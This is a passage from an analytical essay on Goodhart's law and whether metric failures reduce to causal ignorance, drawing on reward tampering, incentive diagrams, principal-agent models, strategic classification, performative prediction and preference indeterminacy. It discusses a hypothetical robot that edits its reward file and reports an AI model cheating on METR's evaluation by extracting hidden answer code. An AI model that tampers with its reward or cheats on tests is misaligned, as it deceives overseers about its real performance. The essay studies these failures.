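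The last agent avoids this difficulty by predicting what the user would have done if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. It needs to know how the user makes corrections, and that process must work the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined world.

All these agents could still tamper with the information that the reward function receives. In a variant of the example, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, which affects the reward by changing the image. Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the image. An agent that knows it has taped a picture to the lens doesn't believe there is a diamond. But this requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs, and observations that sometimes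 reveal to the agent how the task is going.

Even if every assumption holds, these methods only stop the agent from corrupting a reward function. They don't solve the problem of specifying a good one.

### Ignoring one path

Sometimes the designer can't say what she wants for part of the world but knows that the agent shouldn't use it as a means. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. People's political beliefs are an example. Farquhar and colleagues propose rewarding the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

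In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route.

A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if nothing it did could move the person. It therefore treats the short way as blocked even after a push, which makes that route worth 0, and goes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. In this simple case the designer could also subtract 11 for pushing, reducing the reward for the bad plan to −1. But she would have to think of pushing beforehand and decide how bad it is.

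To use the method, the designer must draw the causal diagram and decide, partly on ethical grounds, which parts are delicate. She must also choose what to hold those parts to, such as their present state, a forecast of how they would naturally develop, or the state they would reach under some trusted policy. For plans longer than one step, she generally can't determine the path-specific effect from experiments, but she can calculate it if she has a good simulator.

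The method also assumes that unintended side effects on the delicate part are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommendation system where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, because the method removes the agent's incentive to change them without preventing it from doing so as a side effect. They drifted somewhat even with random recommendations.

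### Which systems have incentives at all?

A designer who draws an influence diagram has to decide which variables are decisions and which are utilities, and a mistake can hide an incentive. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using experiments to tell which are which. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right shape to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

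In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Now somebody moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances swap and the mouse starts going left, so by this definition it is an agent.

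The same test could reveal the factory robot's goal before it edits the file. Suppose someone tells the robot that they have changed the factory so that machines break again immediately after each repair, but the file still counts the repairs. If the robot keeps making repairs as before, its goal is the record rather than working machines.

However, the system must be able to respond to the change. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same of a trained program that no longer learns, so testing one would mean training it again under the new conditions.

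Their approach also exposed a weakness in the graphical test. *Agent Incentives* had proposed a recommendation system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. No path in its diagram runs through the user's later opinions, so the system seems to have no reason to manipulate them. But if the designers fitted the model to past clicks, its predictions reflect how recommendations changed past users' opinions. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would be different, and so would the system's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system is therefore influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. They conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if nothing in the causal model affects the rules for the chance and utility nodes.

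The method's results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits a utility variable, the method labels that variable's causes as utilities instead. Someone who left the file and the reward out of the factory model would therefore conclude that the robot's goal is working machines.

Researchers still use and extend these diagrams. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method in which the agent maximises only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, while the overseer does the long-term thinking. A theorem based on the graphical test shows that such an agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. If editing the file took two steps, such as getting a password and then using it, this agent would have no reason to get the password unless the overseer approved. But it could still have an incentive to tamper in a single step.

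In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws an influence diagram of its task and revises it as it works, which lets people check its reasoning. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how researchers have used related models to define honesty, deception and manipulation. Incentive analysis is descriptive, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes. It identifies what an agent has an incentive to do given a certain graph, so someone still has to get the graph right.

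### Whose ignorance counts?

A defender of the reduction can reply that the robot made no mistake, since its objective was a high number in the file and it got one. The failure was the designer's, because the designer didn't know what the robot would do. On this view, we should apply the formula for EU(i) to the designer, whose action is choosing a reward. The designer's causal diagram then includes the robot and anything it might learn.

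Suppose there is a probability r that the robot will discover how to edit the file. If the designer rewards it by the file, the expected gain in G is 2(1 − r) per hour. She can instead have someone inspect the machines and reward the robot for those that work. This reliably gives 1.5 per hour, rather than 2, because inspections take time. The file is the better choice only if r is below 1/4. A designer who estimates r at 5% will use the file and expect 1.9. If r is really 90%, she will get 0.2 on average instead of 1.5. This is an ordinary metric failure caused by her ignorance.

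The reply succeeds, but it shows that the person with the goal must have the knowledge. Giving it to the agent may do harm, although by Richens and Everitt's theorem an agent can't maximise the record robustly without it. The designer also has to predict what the agent may discover, even if it understands the factory better than she does. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem robust delegation. In one sense the designer has all the power, because she decides what the agent will be like, but in another sense the more intelligent agent has it.

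Suppose the designer knows the robot will edit the file, but no available inspector or sensor can tell a real repair from a fake one. She can still hire people, who repair one machine an hour. G then rises by 1 instead of 2, but this isn't a metric failure, because she had no better option. If a suitable sensor is possible but she doesn't know how to build it, her loss comes from ignorance of engineering, not of what the robot will do. If no such sensor is possible, even complete knowledge and unlimited computation wouldn't get the other machine repaired. The reduction holds in both cases, but in the second it doesn't explain why she is worse off.

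METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a similar problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

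METR knew about the exploits and understood how they raised the score, but it didn't know how well the model would have done on those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the informative long tasks. This is still ignorance, because the missing knowledge is a fact about the model, but finding the exploits didn't remove it.

The reduction is harder to apply when the designer can't specify the goal. Farquhar and colleagues write that, as designers, they don't really understand what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would be. They knew exactly how recommendations changed tastes in the simulation they used, because its rules specify this, so more causal knowledge wouldn't have told them which tastes to encourage. If there is a right answer, they are ignorant of it, and the reduction applies, although Mateusz's key principle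 about causal misunderstanding doesn't. In other cases the designer does know what she wants. For example, she may know which asset price would suit her, but the law may forbid her to reward a program for moving it.

### Agents inside their own diagram

An influence diagram has no rule for the decision node, so it treats the agent as if it were outside the world. But the robot's decisions and its reward both come from a computer inside the factory. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that reward tampering is an example of the wider problem of embedded agency. Like Demski and Garrabrant's character Emmy, an embedded agent can't store a complete diagram of its world, because the diagram would have to include the agent itself.

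This sounds like a shortage of memory, which the reduction allows for. But Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which more computation makes the agent choose worse. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it knows its own program and the rules of its world. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

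Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It looks false, but the agent can prove it:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this.
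5. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P itself.

P therefore has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5, while an agent that gives up early takes the $10. The first agent knew all the facts and proved only true statements, but it misused them to judge an action it wasn't going to take.

Interventions give the right answer here. To work out the effect of do(I = 10), the agent crosses out the rule for its own action and leaves the rule for the world, which pays $10. But it isn't always clear which rules to cross out. Suppose two robots run the same program. Each gets 2 if both repair machines and 1 if both edit the file. If only one edits, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A robot that crosses out only its own rule will edit, because editing earns it 1 more whatever the other does. The other robot reasons identically,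 so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Decision theorists disagree about whether a robot should treat its decision as setting both actions, and the question remains open even if the robot knows every fact about the factory.

Experiments don't fully settle such questions either. An agent could sometimes act at random to see what happens, but the results can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing, so the experiment would give the applicant the wrong idea of what stealing leads to.

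Mateusz can count these cases as ignorance, because he uses the term to include not knowing the right method for inferring what to do. The reduction then holds as long as there is a right method, but it no longer follows from the formula for EU(i), which assumes that the agent knows which variable it is setting.

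## What if other people respond to the metric?

The formula for EU(i) covers only one agent with one goal, but many metrics exist to influence other people. Teachers, borrowers and hospital managers have their own goals, and they may understand the metric better than whoever set it. This suggests an objection to the reduction. If two people want different things, and one can't observe everything the other does, a metric might do harm even if both know exactly how the system works.

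### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, but critics expect teachers to neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and prefer a fixed salary.

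Suppose a teacher puts effort a into basic skills, which the school can measure, and effort b into creative thinking, which it can't. The school wants G = a + 3b, but its metric M is only a. It pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of s per unit of a. She also enjoys the work, which is worth 1 to her per unit of either effort. Her effort costs her a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2, where the last term means that more of one makes the other more tiring. She therefore maximises

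(1 + s)a + b − (a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2)

A little more a gains her 1 + s per unit and costs her a + b/2. A little more b gains her 1 and costs her b + a/2. She stops where the gains equal the costs, which gives, for s between 0 and 1:

a = 2/3 + 4s/3

b = 2/3 − 2s/3

| Bonus s | Basic skills a (the metric) | Creative thinking b | G | G minus the bonuses paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
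| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A bonus of 1 triples the metric and lowers the goal, so a school that knows this pays no bonus. In the model, it could do even better with s = −0.5, which charges the teacher for each unit of a. She would then choose a = 0 and b = 1, which gives G = 3. But Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that paying no incentive can be best if a worker can lower measured performance without effort. The teacher could tell her pupils to leave some answers blank, and so avoid the charge without changing how she teaches.

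If the school could measure b, it could pay 1 per unit of b instead. She would choose a = 0 and b = 2, so G would be 6, or 4 after the bonuses. The school loses a good deal because it can't measure b, but it isn't ignorant of b, since it knows her costs and can calculate that b is 2/3. A bonus on that calculated figure would achieve nothing, because the figure would stay the same whatever she did.

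Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme result about home improvements. Homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays can be very disruptive and such bonuses are common in commercial construction. In the model, a contractor willingly works a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. Even the smallest bonus for speed makes him spend all his time on speed. If a job done without any care is worthless, the best contract is a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can offer the bonus because they can specify and monitor quality better.

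The assumption that careless work is worthless is strong, but some evidence fits the general idea. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which sometimes employ their own salespeople and sometimes use independent agents on commission. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. A firm can also redesign jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest.

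### Putting the response in the diagram

A defender of the reduction can reply that the teacher's response belongs in the school's causal diagram. The school intervenes on the bonus s, which affects a and b, and these affect G. Applying the formula for EU(i) to s gives the right answer, which is to pay no bonus. A school that pays one anyway has made a causal mistake.

This mistake would be easy to make. Suppose that before the bonus, researchers visited many classrooms and recorded a and b. Some teachers enjoy the work more than others, so let its value to a teacher be k per unit instead of 1. She then chooses a = b = 2k/3, which makes G exactly four times a. The researchers find this ratio in every classroom. When the school introduces a bonus of 1, the average teacher raises a to 2, and the ratio predicts a G of 8, but the actual G is 2.

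This is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. A relationship estimated under one policy partly reflects how people responded to that policy, so it may not hold under another. Hennessy and Goodhart quote a strong version by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in which a change of policy "renders previous observations useless" unless the researcher has a structural model, by which he means one that specifies people's preferences, technology and information. In the example, the ratio of 4 no longer holds once the bonus is introduced, but the teacher's costs and her enjoyment of the work stay the same. Someone who knew both could calculate her response to any bonus.

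So the critique supports the reduction, and it also helps specify what the school has to know, which is how a teacher would trade a for b. The classroom visits could not have shown this, because with no bonus every teacher chooses equal amounts of each. A trial of a small bonus would show it, but the school must send the researchers back to record b. With s at 0.1, a rises by 0.13 and b falls by 0.07, so G falls slightly, yet a trial that recorded only test scores would look like a success.

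### Does a good incentive require causal knowledge?

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name strategic classification, where people change their features in response to a rule that classifies or scores them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal models to separate improvement from gaming. A rule incentivises improvement if people's responses to it raise the average value of G, and otherwise it incentivises gaming. For example, a software company might favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule may improve applicants' skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if skilled programmers merely contribute more.

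Their main theorem is about a procedure that takes data on some variables and the costs of changing them, and finds a rule that incentivises improvement whenever one exists. Someone who knows which variables in a causal diagram have an arrow between them, but not which way the arrows point, can work out the direction of every arrow by using the procedure once per arrow. The theorem requires the variables to be bounded and assumes that wherever an arrow runs from V to W, some way of setting V raises the average of W.

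The proof uses the procedure to test whether contributions build skill or skill leads to contributions. The procedure must look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. If contributions build skill, such a rule exists and the procedure must find it. If skill leads to contributions, no rule can work and the procedure must report failure. Either result reveals the direction of causation, which observational data alone generally can't do.

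Miller and colleagues show that whether a rule relies only on causes of the goal doesn't settle whether it is safe. In one of their examples, X causes the goal G, G causes M, and the rule rewards only M. Let x and m be the amounts by which a person changes X and M, and let the reward be m. If the effort required is (x² + m²)/2, the person raises M by 1 and leaves X alone, which is pure gaming. If changing both together takes less effort, so that the total is 0.625x² + 0.5m² − 0.5xm, the person raises M by 1.25 and X by 0.5, and G rises by 0.5 too. The effect of a metric therefore depends on which changes are easiest for people to make, as well as on which variables cause which.

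*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) studies how a program can learn a scoring rule when people respond to the rule by changing their features. Some of those changes also affect the true outcomes, so the program must account for changes in both features and outcomes.

The theorem supports Mateusz's view that metrics fail through causal mistakes, but it covers only a procedure that solves every problem of this kind, and a company can find one good incentive by luck. Miller and colleagues also say their results aren't strictly hardness results, since nothing prevents people from discovering the causes by the usual means, such as experiments. And although the theorem shows that good incentives require causal knowledge, that knowledge isn't always enough, since the school that paid no bonus knew every cause and still got 2.67.

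### Accurate scores and wasted effort

Hennessy and Goodhart make the defender's reply precise for scoring formulas. In their model, a statistician fits a formula to past data that nobody had manipulated, then publishes it. The people it scores can then manipulate their own data at a known cost. Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points for each unit of some feature. A borrower values each point at 1, and exaggerating the feature by m units costs 2m². The borrower maximises 2m − 2m² by choosing m = 0.5, which inflates the score by 1 and costs 0.5.

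A lender who uses the old formula will overrate everyone by 1 point. A lender who understands the borrowers subtracts 1 from every score and predicts as well as if everyone had been honest. If exaggerating is easier for people with higher true values, the lender has to reduce the coefficient of 2 instead of subtracting a constant. Hennessy and Goodhart give a general method for both cases, in which the lender works out how the people in the old data would have manipulated their features under each candidate formula, then chooses the formula that predicts best after that manipulation.

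Their model is good evidence for the reduction, because knowing how people will respond removes all the error in the metric. But the borrowers still manipulate it. A borrower who didn't would save 0.5 but lose a point worth 1, because the lender subtracts the point from everyone. So each borrower spends 0.5 to get the same result as if nobody had manipulated. All of them would be better off if nobody did, and the lender's predictions would be no worse.

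The lender gets accurate predictions and each borrower responds in the best way to the formula, so no one has made a mistake. A planner who cared about the borrowers' costs would accept slightly worse predictions and give the feature less weight. Halving the weight to 1 would cut the waste from 0.5 to 0.125 per borrower, but the lender has no reason to do this because the borrowers bear the cost. The loss comes from a conflict of interests. The reduction doesn't address it, because it concerns what one decision-maker could have done better for its own goal.

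The correction also depends on everyone having the same known costs. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) studies borrowers whose costs are private. Suppose half the borrowers can add 1 to the feature at no cost and the rest can't change it. A reported 3 may be an honest 3 or an inflated 2. A lender who knows the proportions can be right on average but can't tell the two borrowers apart. The lender is ignorant of each borrower's costs, which borrowers with low costs have good reason to hide.

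### Stable rules and optimal rules

An organisation can retrain its scoring rule whenever the data change, instead of modelling how people respond. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses the effects of doing this repeatedly. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even if nobody is gaming the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

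A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each rule is judged by the data it would produce. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two can differ. There are two groups of borrowers, of whom 70% and 30% would repay if nobody made any predictions. A bank predicts a repayment rate of 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second. Because people with good scores get cheaper loans, the predictions move each group's true rate by θ/5, making the true rates 50% ± (20% + θ/5).

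A bank that starts with θ = 20% finds that the rates are now 50% ± 24%. It retrains to 24%, finds 24.8%, and soon settles at 25%:

| Rule | θ | Predicted rates | True rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 25% | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 33.3% | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable rule's predictions come true exactly. The optimal rule exaggerates, but its error is lower because the exaggeration pushes the groups' repayment rates further apart. It is easier to predict who will repay when the rates are closer to 0 or 100%. The rule is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes squared error. The second group repays less often under this rule, so accuracy would be a poor metric for a bank that wanted fewer defaults in that group.

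Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable rule if the error function is suitably curved and small changes to the rule have only small effects on the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal rules lie close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that without such conditions, stable rules can be far from optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the optimum is usually much harder to find because checking it requires knowing how people would respond to every other rule, while checking stability only requires retraining the rule on its own data.

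This fits the reduction well. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the data a rule produces can be seen as the result of an intervention, do(θ). A bank that only retrains its rule therefore lacks causal knowledge, and it may never notice, because a stable rule's predictions keep coming true.

Knowledge alone may not get the bank to the optimum. Suppose the bank announces the optimal rule and borrowers respond. It can now see that 76.7% of the first group will repay, not 83.3%, and it wants to correct its prediction. If borrowers expect the correction, they respond to the corrected rule, and the bank ends up back at 25%. To avoid this, the bank has to be able to commit to a rule that it will later want to change. Hennessy and Goodhart report a similar conclusion from a model by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, in which the person who sets the rule should commit to using the data inefficiently.

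Gamba and Hennesy find that when manipulation is a yes-or-no choice of fixed size, and the feature predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender should commit to giving the feature more weight than the honest data justify. This encourages every borrower to manipulate. If they all add exactly 1, the lender can subtract 1 and recover the true values, which it couldn't do with a mixture of honest and inflated reports. When the feature is a weak predictor, the lender should instead give it less weight, so that few borrowers manipulate it. When the cost of manipulation rises smoothly, as in the 2m² example, the stable and optimal rules are similar.

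### Metrics that people can't foresee

People can't tailor their behaviour to a metric if they don't know what it will be. Suppose a teacher has ten hours for ten topics, and h hours on a topic produce √h units of learning. The exam covers only two topics. If she knows which two, she spends five hours on each, so her pupils learn 2 × √5 ≈ 4.5 units and score 4.5. If the examiner will pick two topics at random after she has finished teaching, her best plan is to spend an hour on each topic. Her pupils then learn 10 units and score 2.

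Randomisation lowers the score but improves the teacher's incentive. When each topic is equally likely to appear, her expected score is always one fifth of what the pupils learn in total, so anything that raises one raises the other. Her ignorance prevents a failure here, but this doesn't contradict the reduction, because the goal belongs to the examiner, who knows how the exam works. If no exam can test creative thinking, though, choosing at random among testable topics gives her no reason to teach it.

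Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes several versions of this idea: keeping the metric secret, randomising its components or their weights, or choosing part of it after people have acted. CNA (2022), an American research organisation, similarly recommends collecting data secretly and using data that the organisation being measured didn't produce. For example, the ambulance service's records could have shown how long patients waited outside emergency departments in English hospitals.

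Manheim describes the drawbacks of these methods. A secret metric becomes less secret as people see who gets rewarded and infer why, and insiders may reveal it. It also motivates only people who can guess what the organisation wants, because others have nothing to aim at. Random or delayed rewards can seem unfair and motivate people less. Choosing the metric afterwards lets managers favour their friends, although they can reduce this risk by announcing in advance how they will choose.

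A metric can't always be kept secret. Gamba and Hennesy quote the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac as saying that regulated markets strongly require lenders to be able to explain how each variable affects a score. Borrowers who understand their scores can contest mistakes, but they can also manipulate the scores more easily.

### Peacocks and dopamine

In all these cases people understand the metric and respond to it deliberately. Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza argue that the same kind of failure, which they call proxy failure, also occurs where nobody intends anything. Braganza contrasts two examples in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). In colonial Hanoi, the French government paid citizens for each rat's tail they delivered. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, presumably left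 alive to breed, and some people even set up rat farms. The second example, the peacock's tail, involves no such intent. On one theory, peahens came to prefer large tails because they were at first a useful sign of a healthy male. Tails then grew until their disadvantages outweighed the advantage in attracting mates.

The four researchers' paper is titled *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that helps animals learn which actions to repeat. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the brain learns to repeat taking the drug whether or not it benefits the animal. A person with an addiction may have no false beliefs about the drug.

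However, ignorance can include missing information as well as false belief. A peahen relies on the tail because she can't observe a male's health directly, and the reduction can count that as ignorance. Braganza similarly thinks that proxies are unavoidable partly because decisions almost always rest on incomplete information, as when a school can't directly observe what its pupils know.

But more information might not help the peahen. Suppose her sons would be 20% more likely to survive if she chose a healthy male with a short tail, but would attract twice as many mates if she chose a male with a long tail. She would have more grandchildren by choosing the long tail, even if she knew exactly how healthy both males were. If all peahens stopped preferring long tails at the same time, each would do better to choose a healthy male. She is in the same position as the borrowers who manipulate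 their data because everyone else does.

Braganza accepts that competition can limit the damage proxies do, since a firm whose internal targets led it to make unusable products would go out of business. But he adds that profit is itself a proxy for welfare and may fail too. He thinks combining several proxies almost always helps, but each addition can expose another neglected part of the goal, which leads to yet another proxy. He calls this the proxy treadmill. His father, who worked in a hospital, watched the share of administrative staff grow, which left less time and money for treating patients.

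## What if there is no definite goal to be ignorant of?

Adding a proxy for each neglected part of a goal makes sense only if the goal has definite parts. The reduction depends on a similar assumption. When the designers of a recommendation system don't know which tastes to encourage, a defender of the reduction can call them ignorant of their own goal, but they can be ignorant of it only if there is a fact about what it is.

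*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls "human values" a notoriously imprecise term. A prominent way to make it precise is to define values as preferences, which decision theory can represent with a utility function U. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a series on Goodhart's law, Charlie Steiner argues that people's preferences aren't definite enough for this.

### Two models of one person

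Steiner notes that people are physical systems with no utility function written in their brains. To say what someone wants, an observer has to model them as an agent with beliefs, wants and limits. The observer must decide what counts as part of the person, which of their conflicting statements to go by, how to weigh a craving for bacon against a wish to stay slim, and how to extend the model to situations the person has never faced. Steiner holds that no way of making these choices is privileged, and that different choices can lead to very different conclusions about what the person wants.

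Suppose Maria spends each evening either reading or scrolling on her phone. When the phone is on the table, she scrolls on 80% of evenings. When it is in another room, she fetches it and scrolls on 27%. Her flatmate decides where the phone goes and wants to give Maria what she wants.

We assume the odds of scrolling are e^s to 1, where s is the sum of everything that draws her to the phone minus everything that puts her off. Then s is 1.4 when the phone is on the table and −1 when it is in the other room. In the "liking" model, she enjoys scrolling more than reading but hates getting up to fetch the phone. In the "habit" model, she would rather read, but seeing the phone triggers a habit that raises s without reflecting anything she wants.

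| | Liking model | Habit model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scrolling compared with reading | 1.4 | −1 |
| Cost of fetching the phone | 2.4 | 0 |
| Pull of habit when the phone is in sight | 0 | 2.4 |
| Chance of scrolling, phone on the table | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of scrolling, phone in the other room | 27% | 27% |
| Expected value, phone on the table | 0.8 × 1.4 ≈ 1.1 | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| Expected value, phone in the other room | 0.27 × (1.4 − 2.4) = −0.27 | 0.27 × (−1) = −0.27 |

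Both models fit her behaviour equally well. But the liking model implies that the flatmate should leave the phone on the table, while the habit model implies that the flatmate should move it.

The flatmate could ask Maria, who says she wishes she read more. This supports the habit model if Maria's statements count for more than her choices, but people also claim to want things because they sound respectable. A brain scan might show how the sight of the phone affects Maria, but the flatmate would still have to decide whether that effect was a want or a habit. A random trial was enough to show whether length produces quality in the example of padded answers, but no trial can show what Maria wants until someone has decided what counts as wanting something.

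### Bad optimisation without true values

The flatmate's model is a metric for what Maria wants. We seem to need the true goal to compare it with before we can say that it fails, but Steiner tries to do without one.

We can often call an outcome bad without knowing anyone's exact utility function. Trainers once rewarded dolphins with a fish for each piece of rubbish removed from their pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Almost any useful model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone helps to predict what they do in many situations without making the model too complicated. Someone who has only ever been given one banana can still competently prefer two, if that preference explains how they react. We can call an outcome bad when the competent preferences overwhelmingly agree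 that it is. Steiner thinks they do agree in most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, and that people in those examples are simply wrong about what optimising the metric will produce.

In harder cases, Steiner compares each model with other reasonable models. Optimisation goes wrong when it drives the world to a state that scores highly under one model but not under the others. Suppose an ordinary meal scores 7 out of 10 under each of ten models of someone's tastes. A strange meal scores 2 under nine of them and 1,000 under the last, so its average is 101.8, compared with 7 for the ordinary meal. Choosing by the average would be reasonable if exactly one model were true and each was equally likely. But if all ten are acceptable descriptions of the same person, nothing requires us to average them, and Steiner prefers a rule that gives more weight to the low scores.

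He also describes bad behaviour that doesn't show up as a low score on a true utility function. An optimiser might model people, or settle conflicts between models, in ways those people object to. It might also push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences. The first two problems depend on what he calls meta-preferences, preferences about how others should infer one's preferences. If Maria wants people to go by what she says, a flatmate who adopts the liking model has gone wrong by that standard.

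But the flatmate has to infer Maria's meta-preferences too, which involves the same kinds of choice. Steiner admits that his account is self-referential and thinks this is acceptable. He also lists several unsolved problems, such as how to compare preferences between models that describe the world in different terms. So his account provides a way to describe bad optimisation but doesn't yet provide a procedure for avoiding it.

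### Hard to find, or not there?

A commenter on Steiner's introduction to the series objects that his points are all about inference, and that they show a good account of someone's values would be hard to find or define, but not that none exists. Steiner replies that he is mainly arguing against the naive picture in which people have a utility function and we judge an AI system by comparing its results with that function.

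The objection seems right that if two models fit the same evidence, this shows only that the evidence is insufficient to choose between them. To conclude that there is no fact about what Maria wants, one has to add that only physical facts about her and her surroundings could settle the question, and that they don't. Steiner relies on this step, and someone who believes in further facts about value would reject it.

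The same commenter points out that warnings based on Goodhart's law don't require true values to exist. Optimising a metric is risky even when there is a correct goal to approximate, and may be riskier when there isn't. The reduction depends much more on true values, because it explains failures by ignorance.

Another commenter suggests that it doesn't matter if people's preferences vary with their environment, as long as they are consistent within each environment and about which environment to be in. Steiner answers that people aren't consistent even within one environment. Maria's case illustrates the difficulty, because the two models differ on what she wants even when the phone stays on the table.

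### Defining the goal by a procedure

Armstrong constructs a utility function instead of searching for a hidden one. In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he explains that this requires "normative assumptions", which specify how each observation should change the estimate of a person's values. For example, one might assume that people's calm statements take precedence over their actions when the two conflict. Scrolling is then worth −1 to Maria, whereas it would be worth 1.4 if actions took precedence.

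Once someone has fixed the rule, Maria's goal is definite, and the flatmate can be ignorant of it. The flatmate may not have heard what Maria says in calm moments, or may have heard it but not worked out what it implies. Both cases fit the reduction. Armstrong adds that the procedure doesn't have to cover every future problem in advance, as long as it would detect any that came up.

But the procedure can't show that its own normative assumptions are right. If the flatmate asks whether to go by Maria's statements or her actions, using either rule to decide would lead back to that same rule. Armstrong and Steiner partly agree on this. Steiner credits Armstrong with the idea that human preferences are under-defined and that people can choose a way of defining their preferences that seems good to them. Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function, while Steiner is more interested in new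 methods for learning the whole structure of people's preferences.

### How much has to be definite?

Demski writes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that if we don't assume a true utility function, it isn't clear how to ask how well an agent is doing. Neth's balance conditions suggest that a much weaker assumption is often enough, because they need only a best state or a ranking of states. The ranking can leave some pairs of states unordered.

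His example with happiness x and beauty y can illustrate this. Suppose G = x + wy, and the only fact about w is that it lies between 0.5 and 2. Maximising happiness takes the world from (3, 3) to about (4.25, 0). The starting state is worth 3 + 3w, which is at least 4.5, and the final state is worth about 4.25. So maximising happiness lowers G for every permitted value of w.

A smaller move, from (3, 3) to (4, 2), improves things if w is below 1 and makes them worse if w is above 1, so there is no fact about whether the optimiser should have made it. An indefinite goal can still give definite answers about large losses, but it doesn't always. For example, the two models of Maria rank the flatmate's options in opposite orders.

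### When the metric changes the goal

Metrics can also change what people care about. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily Fitbit goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

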